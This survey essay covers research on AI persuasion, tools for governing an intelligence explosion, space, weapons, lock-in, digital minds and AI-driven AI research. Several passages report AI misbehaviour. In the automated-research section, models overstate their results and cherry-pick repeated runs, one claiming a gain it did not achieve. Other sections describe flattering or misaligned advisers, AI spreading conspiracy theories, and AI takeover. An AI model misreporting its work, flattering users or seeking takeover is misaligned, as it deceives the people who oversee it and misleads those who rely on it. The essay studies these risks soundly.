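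### How persuasive AI is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model tried to change their minds. The conversations shifted ratings by about 9 points on average. With GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later.

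Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main training run. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. If the trend for compute continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't produce irresistible persuasion through scale alone, though it might through new training methods. Extra training for persuasion also made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so this ability won't stay with the richest companies.

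The best tactic for persuading people was to give them a lot of facts. But when the researchers told the more persuasive GPT-4o to do this, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

AI also beats skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research their topics and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers coached the debaters and made the AI write short messages at human speed, the two did equally well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying more information, much of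 which people can't check during a conversation.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it got extra signatures mostly from people who did. Someone trying to seize power might care more about getting existing supporters to act than about converting opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would miss the AI's effect on those supporters.

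The researchers paid these participants, whereas real campaigns struggle to get anyone's attention. Suppose a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have such a conversation and moved each of them by 13 points. Average opinion would move by 0.65 points, and if 40% of the effect lasted a month, about 0.26 points would remain. That could decide a very close vote but wouldn't give anyone control of a country. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day is in a stronger position because it doesn't have to win their attention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that earlier experiments also didn't track how often models resort to manipulation.

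### Whether truth has an advantage

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss their evidence for it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence.

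*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time. The usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Telling people that the AI was trying to change their minds made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. These are large effects for a few minutes' work, but only 23% of people who started above the midpoint of the scale, leaning towards the theory, finished the conversation below it.

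Old conspiracy theories are an easy case because investigators have had decades to collect evidence against them. During an intelligence explosion, people would have to judge events that nobody had investigated yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI chats within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points more after those chats than after an unrelated chat. Little was known about the gunman in the Trump case, so the AI relied less on facts and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions. Participants in the Trump experiment were later less suspicious about a second attempt on his life, but the Kirk experiment had no clear effect on beliefs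 about a later mass shooting.

AI can also spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Average belief changed as follows:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
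| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary safeguards, free to lie | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary safeguards, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Truth had no clear advantage until the researchers told the model to be accurate, which cut the harm by about two-thirds and left the benefit almost unchanged. The newer GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. So developers can give truth an advantage, but someone who trains a small open model for persuasion can leave out these safeguards.

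When the AI later corrected its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. This is encouraging, though in real life someone would first have to find out who had been misled. People's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading one, so the experiments so far offer little support for the fear of blanket distrust.

### Getting useful tools sooner

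Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people should speed up particular uses of AI instead of waiting for companies to develop them. These uses include fact-checkers, forecasters, negotiation aids, treaty-monitoring systems, and screening to stop people from making pandemic viruses.

Two governments could each tell an AI negotiation aid their real limits in confidence. In the earlier bargaining example, neither the US nor China would want to admit how small a share it would accept, but the system could announce that a deal was possible without revealing either number. Both governments would have to trust the system to keep their limits secret.

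Forecasts are easier to grade than most advice because they can eventually be checked against events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36, so lower is better. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* imagines a service as easy to use as a search engine that would match superforecasters, people who consistently beat others in forecasting tournaments. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, whose author builds tools for analysing decisions, says AI forecasters have been surprisingly competent in some experiments. But a good record on elections and prices wouldn't prove much about how well AI could forecast an intelligence explosion, which has no precedent.

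Companies will build many of these tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that outsiders may speed up the most profitable tools by only weeks or months, although they could speed up others by years. Even a few months can change the order of events. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus arrives in March, and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA is ready in June. Speeding up the screening system by four months would make it ready in February, before the threat arrives.

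They suggest several ways to bring a tool forward. The table gives an example of each.

| Lever | Why it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models learn a task from examples | Collect decisions that people later recognised as mistakes |
| Evaluation | Developers can train a model on whatever they can score | Build a benchmark for negotiation |
| Scaffolding | Extra software gets more out of an existing model | Let a forecasting model search for evidence and check its sums |
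| Compute | Automated research depends on how many chips it gets | Persuade a company to reserve chips for alignment research |
| Adoption | A tool does nothing until people use it | Make it simple and private, and earn a good reputation |

One person or organisation can do most of this work without permission, whereas a Halt needs many governments to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools. That share is a guess, but the argument for doing some of this work doesn't depend on it. Better fact-checkers and virus screening would be useful even if AI improved slowly, though a head start of a few months is especially valuable only if progress is rapid.

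Building these tools could also speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some of them, such as negotiation aids, are peripheral to AI progress. This argument is weaker for tools that automate alignment research, since a company could use a similar system to make its models more capable. Coordination tools could also help a small group seize and keep power. A tool for making binding promises could be used for extortion, because it could make threats binding too.

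### Which research AI could take over

Once AI can do a lot of intellectual work cheaply, it could help with governance research. According to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, the best tasks to automate come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current or near-future models. Searching every arms-control treaty for its inspection rules fits this description, but deciding whether an AI treaty would be worth the loss of national independence does not.

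In Forethought's *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes between running experiments, doing the conceptual work of deciding what alignment should aim for, and making a particular system more aligned. Governance research divides in a similar way. AI will probably be good at collecting evidence before it is good at deciding what a fair division of power would look like, partly because people can check evidence more easily. It may also work well with the concepts people give it long before it can invent better ones, which is a reason for human researchers to spend more of their time now on getting the concepts right.

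**What to prepare.** Published papers leave out most of the thinking that went into them, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that researchers also save working notes and conversations for training future models. Researchers also need to ask answerable questions. A question that names a decision, a decision-maker and a deadline gives an AI much more to work with than "How should the world govern superintelligence?" Researchers should also agree on how to grade the answers before seeing them.

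During an intelligence explosion, a company could use every spare chip to improve its models, so it is unlikely to offer many for policy research unless it has already promised to. Officials will also need practice using AI advisers. A minister who has used one for routine decisions for a year will have a much better idea of when to believe it in a crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid technological change to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI could do much of the thinking, but only if it is ready before people have to make decisions.

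Suppose a parliament will vote on a law in 24 months and needs the analysis nine months earlier, by month 15. AI that can do the analysis is equally likely to arrive at any time between month 6 and month 30. The chance that it arrives soon enough depends on what people have done beforehand:

| Preparation | AI must arrive by | Chance of help in time |
|---|---|---|
| None, so officials need six months to arrange data, access and checks | Month 9 | 13% |
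| Everything ready in advance | Month 15 | 38% |
| Everything ready, and the AI arrives three months sooner | Month 15 | 50% |

In this example, preparation triples the chance that the AI will help. But even in the best case, the parliament has to rely on human researchers half the time, so the researchers can't just wait for the AI. A fast takeoff might force an earlier decision, because the AI that could do the analysis might also cause the emergency.

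### An example: how long should developers wait?

Amodei has proposed that a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. How many days it should wait is a fairly typical governance question. People could do some of the work of answering it now and leave the rest to AI.

| Part of the question | Work for people now | Work to leave to AI |
|---|---|---|
| When does the wait apply? | Define "much stronger" clearly enough for a court | Test new models against the definition and look for loopholes |
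| What would the time achieve? | Get companies to record how long each safety test takes and what it finds | Analyse all the records and identify the tests worth waiting for |
| What would rivals do? | Decide who may collect the information, and start collecting it | Estimate the effects of different waits and update them every week |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Debate it in public and make someone responsible for deciding | Show how the best wait depends on the answer |

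The law is the most urgent part. If lawmakers fix the wait at 90 days, an AI that later finds good reasons for 30 or 200 days can't help much until they change the law. Lawmakers could instead let a regulator adjust the number within limits. That would make it easier to use better advice, but it would also give companies a reason to lobby every few months.

Researchers should still make a rough estimate by hand. The estimate would be useful if the AI came too late, and making it once would teach them what a good answer looks like.

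### Can anyone trust the answers?

The most serious problem with AI advice is that somebody has to check it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable way to check a plan to prevent a war. If an expert can check an AI's report in a fifth of the time she would need to write one, she can get through only five times as many reports as before, however many the AI writes. For governance research to speed up a hundredfold, AI would also have to do much of the checking, and people would then have to trust the AI checkers.

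Experts also can't judge advice by how convincing it sounds. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the arguments of the AI that misled them as stronger than those of the AI that corrected them. A better test would give the AI the information that officials had before some past decision, then compare its advice with what happened. Researchers would need obscure or unpublished cases, since the famous ones may be in a model's training data.

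An AI adviser may also flatter its user. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by asking the same question twice, once as a president who wants to attack and once as one who doesn't. If the recommendation changes with the president's wishes, the adviser is no use. Misalignment is harder to detect, because a capable system with its own goals could pass this test and still give bad advice on the few questions that affect those goals. Questions about how to control AI are the most obvious examples, so people should check more of those answers themselves. Comparing answers from several companies' systems would help, but less than it seems if the systems were all trained on similar data.

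Even excellent AI advice has no effect if leaders ignore it. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* says that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and probably didn't get their jobs by being brilliant at it. AI might therefore improve their strategy quite easily, but they may not ask for help with something they spend so little time on.

A commenter on *AI tools for strategic awareness* who has worked in scenario planning said that much of the benefit of a planning exercise comes from bringing the right people together to think about the future, and that the reports often go unread. If AI produced the scenarios on its own, officials might lose their planning skills and consider only the options it presented. Governments could avoid some of this by leaving the planning to officials and using AI to improve the exercises, for example by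 having it play a foreign power.

Rival governments will have AI advisers too. Better strategic advice for everyone could leave the balance of power unchanged and make each country quicker to exploit the others' mistakes. But some tools work better when both sides have them. If two governments are both too confident of winning the race to settle for a share, a forecaster whose record both trust might bring their estimates closer together and make a deal possible. If the forecast instead showed that one government was almost certain to win, that government would have less reason to negotiate.

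## Space resources, new weapons, lock-in and digital minds

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of progress in a decade. That would leave governments much less time for questions that most of them can put off when technology advances at its usual pace, such as who owns an asteroid or whether a computer program can have rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges therefore include the settlement of space, new weapons, lock-in (an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse) and the treatment of digital minds (AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own).

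### How a small lead widens

Under exponential growth, a country that starts ahead stays ahead by the same proportion. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the proportional lead widens even when both countries follow the same path. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). If the leader is one unit of time ahead, its economy is e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower's.

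| Time | Follower's economy | Leader's economy | Leader's advantage | Advantage if both grew exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 55 | 8,100 | about 150 times | 2.7 times |

The follower is never more than one unit of time behind, but the leader's advantage from that delay keeps growing. The example doesn't specify whether the unit is a month or a decade, and it leaves out trade, copying and theft, all of which could help the follower. One commenter in the online discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* said that, with this kind of growth, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade gains an ever larger share of world output. Few countries could meet that condition alone.

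Growth also has to keep accelerating, but on Earth the leader would run short of energy and land first, and the follower could then catch up. Expanding into space would greatly raise those limits, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light.

### Claiming the Solar System

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a head start in space to Russia's expansion. Russia increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and it is still powerful largely because of that land. In space, a country could take resources without fighting anyone or making anyone poorer. Suppose robots on the Moon could build copies of themselves and doubled in number every month. By the time a rival arrived a year later, the first country would have 4,096 robots for each one it had landed.

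In Forethought's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse consider whether a country could keep rivals out by occupying scarce places, such as the best orbits and lunar sites, or by shooting down their rockets. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage. Even a 5% chance would make this a grand challenge if good policy could remove the risk and domination by one country would reduce the future's value by at least 2%.

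The US is the obvious candidate. It could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying, according to a November 2026 podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*. It also plans a missile shield called Golden Dome, which would include many interceptors in orbit to hit missiles shortly after launch, according to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). The idea goes back to 1961, and the current version closely resembles Brilliant Pebbles, from the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile could presumably also hit a rocket carrying a rival's mining robots. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, or by attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the US to build the capability but hold back from using it.

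### The energy cost of leaving

The stakes are larger beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that accelerating ten billion 1 kg probes, about one for each galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. The claim is easy to check:

1. At 99% of light speed, the relativistic factor γ is 1/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 7.09.
2. Each probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc². For 1 kg, that is about 5.5 × 10^17 joules.
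3. Ten billion probes need 5.5 × 10^27 joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so the total is about 14 seconds of its output.

The claim therefore holds with room to spare, although the energy figure is a minimum that leaves out waste and the problem of slowing down on arrival. Humanity would need around ten million years to produce that much energy at its current rate. If solar collectors caught 0.1% of the Sun's light and a tenth of that energy went into the probes, supplying the energy would take about 40 hours. Interstellar settlement is therefore out of reach until an industrial explosion is well under way, but it could then quite suddenly require only a small share of the available energy.

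Probes launched at nearly the speed of light would be hard for later ones to overtake. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that settled star systems might be easy to defend, partly because a cloud of dust would destroy anything arriving at such speeds. If so, whoever launched first could keep what they reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they know of no standard analysis of this question.

### The law and the talks

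The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, but it doesn't clearly say who owns material that a company digs up there. The US, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let their companies keep it, and Russia has criticised this approach. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, so it wouldn't prevent Golden Dome. Any member can also leave with a year's notice.

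MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027, with a proposed UN conference, UNISPACE IV, in mind. That now looks optimistic. The *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), lists 12 to 23 July 2027 as possible dates and includes space resources among the topics. But Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that in June 2026 the UN's space committee (COPUOS) failed to agree on the conference, although many members supported it and Austria offered to pay a significant part of the cost. The committee, which has 110 member states and decides everything by consensus, also failed to agree on its own agenda for 2027.

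According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed settling the matter by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The outcome would then go to the General Assembly.

Work on governing space mining has got a little further. UNOOSA's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* separates the concepts on which members broadly agree from possible additions. According to the record of the UN's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a consolidated draft was due by early September 2026, with up to six further meetings from 24 September. The principles would be recommendations, which are much weaker than a treaty.

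MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Researchers would still have to work out how to measure both triggers and who would declare that one had been met. Stone and a colleague are setting up a separate organisation to work on space governance, as Stone announced in *jordanstone's quick takes*. Its planned subjects include orbital data centres and military activity beyond Earth orbit.

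The best reason to doubt that space deserves this attention is that the contest may be over before space matters. The commenter who described the conditions for a widening lead guessed that Earth has enough room for growth to give one country a decisive strategic advantage. The reply in the *3 stages of competition for the long term future* discussion was that space might add other advantages, such as the ability to block rivals' access. If the commenter is right, rules about who controls the first automated factories matter more than rules about asteroids. There may be time to find out, since Parrack and Moorhouse think even data centres in orbit are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030.

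### Weapons and the balance of offence and defence

Golden Dome also shows why it is hard to call a technology purely defensive. A country with an effective missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was finished. A leading power might also start a war because a rival was about to overtake it. Diplomats have faced both problems before, but in a fast intelligence explosion the balance of power could change within months.

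An industrial explosion could also produce much larger arsenals. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because countries invented nuclear weapons and then mass-produced them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nuclear war fought with today's weapons probably wouldn't cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, though some climate scientists disagree. They think a war fought with many times more weapons could.

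They also worry about swarms of small armed drones. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. This is a serious problem for arms control, because satellites can help inspectors count missile silos but can't show them what is in a hangar.

Engineered pathogens could let small groups carry out mass killings, because making and using them doesn't require a large army or factory. Better biotechnology would also reduce the money and expertise required. Governments can prepare by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and installing ultraviolet lights that kill germs in indoor air.

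Faster progress would help defenders too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first, because there are many gaps to exploit, and defenders may benefit later, once they can cover almost all of them. This is a reason for hope about the long run, but people would still be at risk during the period when attackers are ahead.

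Even if the balance between attack and defence stays the same, it can become more dangerous as the number of weapons grows. If a defence stops 99% of drones, an attack by 100 gets one through and an attack by 100,000 gets 1,000 through. To let only one through in the larger attack, the defence would have to stop 99.999%. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that drones may currently favour attackers, since a swarm costs much less to build than to stop.

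Most of the research they want therefore aims to get protective technology ready before the weapons it protects against. They also think the rules governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build later.

The case for urgency is uneven, however. Large arsenals and drone fleets need factories and materials, so an intelligence explosion confined to software could produce excellent drone designs without the means to build them. The case for protection against pathogens depends much less on forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because natural pandemics would make it worth having even if AI stopped improving.

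### Could a regime last forever?

Regimes usually end because supporters desert them, successors change course or rivals defeat them. AI could make the first two much less likely. Loyal AI could replace human supporters, as it could in a coup, and AI surveillance and lie detection could expose dissenters before they organised. A ruler could also save a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing the AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its loyalty never drifted.

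Commitments could become permanent too. Two countries might build their automated armies to enforce a treaty, then be unable to change it even though both regretted it. But such a treaty could prevent a war, and the same surveillance that catches dissenters could catch terrorists or people planning a coup, so simple bans on the technology are unattractive. Researchers instead have to ask which commitments should expire, who may cancel them, and what a world government's constitution should contain if it might last for a very long time.

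*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that lock-in is possible. They argue that AGI would let an institution preserve a complex set of values and pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would need enough power to defeat any challenger and AI aligned with its values. They claim only that this would become technically feasible, not that it will happen.

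Part of their argument is that a regime can preserve its values for longer by storing several copies of them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy then has a 63% chance of being corrupted within a century. If the regime keeps five copies, compares them every year and repairs any that disagree with the majority, the chance of failure over a century falls to about 0.1%. With fifteen copies, the chance of failure over a million years is less than one in a million.

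Majority voting corrects only independent errors, though. If all fifteen copies have the same flaw, they will agree on the wrong answer. Corruption is also just one of the things that can end a regime. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to keep its annual risk of collapse from all causes below about one in 1.4 million, and nobody has any experience that could justify confidence that the risk is that low.

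A regime would also have to interpret its old values in new situations. If it never updated its AI systems, they might be unable to cope with later inventions, but each update could change the regime's values. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the regime could keep the original systems and consult them about any proposed change. That seems plausible for changes the original systems could understand, but less plausible for discoveries that would overturn the ideas in which the regime had stated its values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to produce some discoveries of this kind.

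The argument for working on lock-in holds even if no regime would be permanent. A dictatorship that lasted three centuries would be a disaster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count a regime as a grand challenge even if a revolution is very unlikely but still possible. The dispute over permanence matters more to people who justify the work by its effect on the next billion years, since even a small annual chance of collapse would greatly shorten a regime's expected life.

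Some proposed safeguards would create lock-in of their own. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor argue that nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony from doing something terrible. They propose that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligence powerful enough to enforce a few universal rules on its colony. They acknowledge that identical superintelligences might all fail in the same way, and that any mistake in the rules could become permanent.

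For the nearer term, Stefan Torges has suggested laws on how governments may use AI, more oversight by other branches of government, and model specs written for government systems. These would make it harder to build a lasting dictatorship, and preventing one is probably easier than ending it.

### Digital minds

A lasting regime could also preserve a mistake about which beings matter morally. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so developers may create enormous numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if AI improved at half its recent rate, AI research effort could grow another million-fold within a decade of overtaking human research effort. If the number of digital minds grew as much, a practice that initially affected a thousand of them would come to affect a billion.

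People could mistakenly treat conscious AI systems as tools. The result could resemble factory farming, where chickens have no say and companies have bred them to grow about four times faster than in the 1950s. People could also mistakenly treat unconscious systems as people, and give up wealth and political power for their sake.

Asking AI systems whether they have feelings won't settle the question, because training can change their answers. A company that sells AI companions has a reason to make them act as if they have feelings, while a company that sells AI workers has a reason to train them to deny it.

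Institutions have begun to respond in opposite ways. In 2025 Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models, let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights of models it had released publicly. The constitution it published for Claude in 2026 describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. An Ohio state legislator introduced a bill in 2025 that would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. A law that declares an answer before the question is settled would be harder to correct than Anthropic's measures, which are cheap and easy to reverse if they turn out to be unnecessary.

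MacAskill and Moorhouse want researchers to work out which rights would be desirable for digital minds, and under what conditions. They suggest considering the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They also propose design rules, such as requiring that any sentient system be able to say what it wants and refuse a task for good reason. Some human rights would need a different form. For example, if a digital mind asked to be switched off permanently, the law would have to stop anyone from restarting it from a saved copy.

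Voting is much harder. If every running copy had a vote, power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. An AI that started as one copy and doubled every week would outnumber 150 million human voters in 28 weeks. Giving one vote to each model would prevent this, but a million copies that had led separate lives for years would then share one vote. Giving AI systems no votes would avoid both problems but would leave possibly billions of minds without representation.

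Giving AI systems rights could also conflict with keeping them under control. Developers test models in deceptive scenarios, retrain them and shut them down, often without asking for the models' consent. Strong welfare protections might rule out some of these methods, and an AI with money and legal standing would be better placed to take over if it tried.

But rights might also give a misaligned AI less reason to rebel. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a modest payment to a small chance of seizing everything. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral AI would want at least 5% of all resources to cooperate. If it instead valued resources at their square root, like the cautious countries in the earlier bargaining example, it would accept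 0.25%. The offer works only if the AI expects to be allowed to keep the payment, which is a practical argument for property rights.

Current AI systems may have no experiences at all, and no experiment can yet show whether they do. A researcher could therefore spend years on digital welfare without helping anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly avoid this problem by arguing that regulation shouldn't depend on agreement about which systems are conscious. The law already lets corporations own property, sign contracts and go to court, although nobody thinks a corporation can suffer. Similar rights for AI could help people settle who is liable for an agent's actions and make deals with it. Rules against cruelty to AI are harder to justify this way, because their value depends on whether AI systems can suffer.

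## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The case for urgency in most of these agendas rests on the idea that AI will improve AI. Discussions of the evidence often conflate three claims: that AI helps researchers, that AI research has sped up, and that the speed-up will sustain itself until it becomes an explosion. AI could help researchers a great deal without speeding up the field if they spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments. Research could also run at twice its old pace for years without leading to an explosion. A fast takeoff requires the acceleration to sustain itself, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that research has sped up.

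### Estimates of r

In the toy model, progress keeps accelerating only if r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Researchers estimate r from past data by counting how many times efficiency doubled over some period and dividing by the number of times cumulative effort doubled.

Both counts are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues put recent gains from algorithms at about threefold a year, which is 1.6 doublings. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them at about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. Research effort is harder still to measure, because it includes the skill of the researchers as well as their number. Two plausible growth rates for effort give very different answers:

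| Cumulative effort grows each year | r if efficiency grows threefold | r if efficiency grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for this uncertainty by using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes both a rapid slowdown and a very fast explosion. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate's data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would now help more than further argument.

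The estimates are harder to apply because the historical gains came while companies were also buying many more chips for experiments, and the software feedback loop has to work without that growth. If labour and chips contribute equally to research, doubling the labour alone raises total effort by a factor of only 1.4, which halves the effective value of r. An r of 1.6 becomes 0.8, which is too low for an explosion, while an r of 2.6 becomes 1.3, which is still high enough. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would offset some of this, unless experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

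In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged a self-sustaining loop about as likely as not, which was reasonable with so much unsettled. Most of the evidence since then concerns how much AI can do, not r.

### What AI can do alone and with people

The toy model assumes that AI does all the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how close AI is to doing this. They took two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credit to run experiments and full access to the web, though it couldn't look up the unpublished findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers, having spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as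 conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with much the same ideas as the human authors, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

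Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower task set by Epoch AI, with a score to improve. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of refining a model after its main training run. It compared the results with a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

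Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up left its repeats out. Somebody therefore had to check everything, which uses up much of the time that automation is supposed to save. Newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't match it, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the only problem.

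These experiments are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 couldn't run AI research by themselves. They don't measure how much the same models help a person who chooses the question and notices when an approach has failed. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure that.

In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that its trials had become less reliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing two models. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed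 about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, but it supports the claim that AI helps researchers and that newer models help more.

### Has the whole field sped up?

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

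The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

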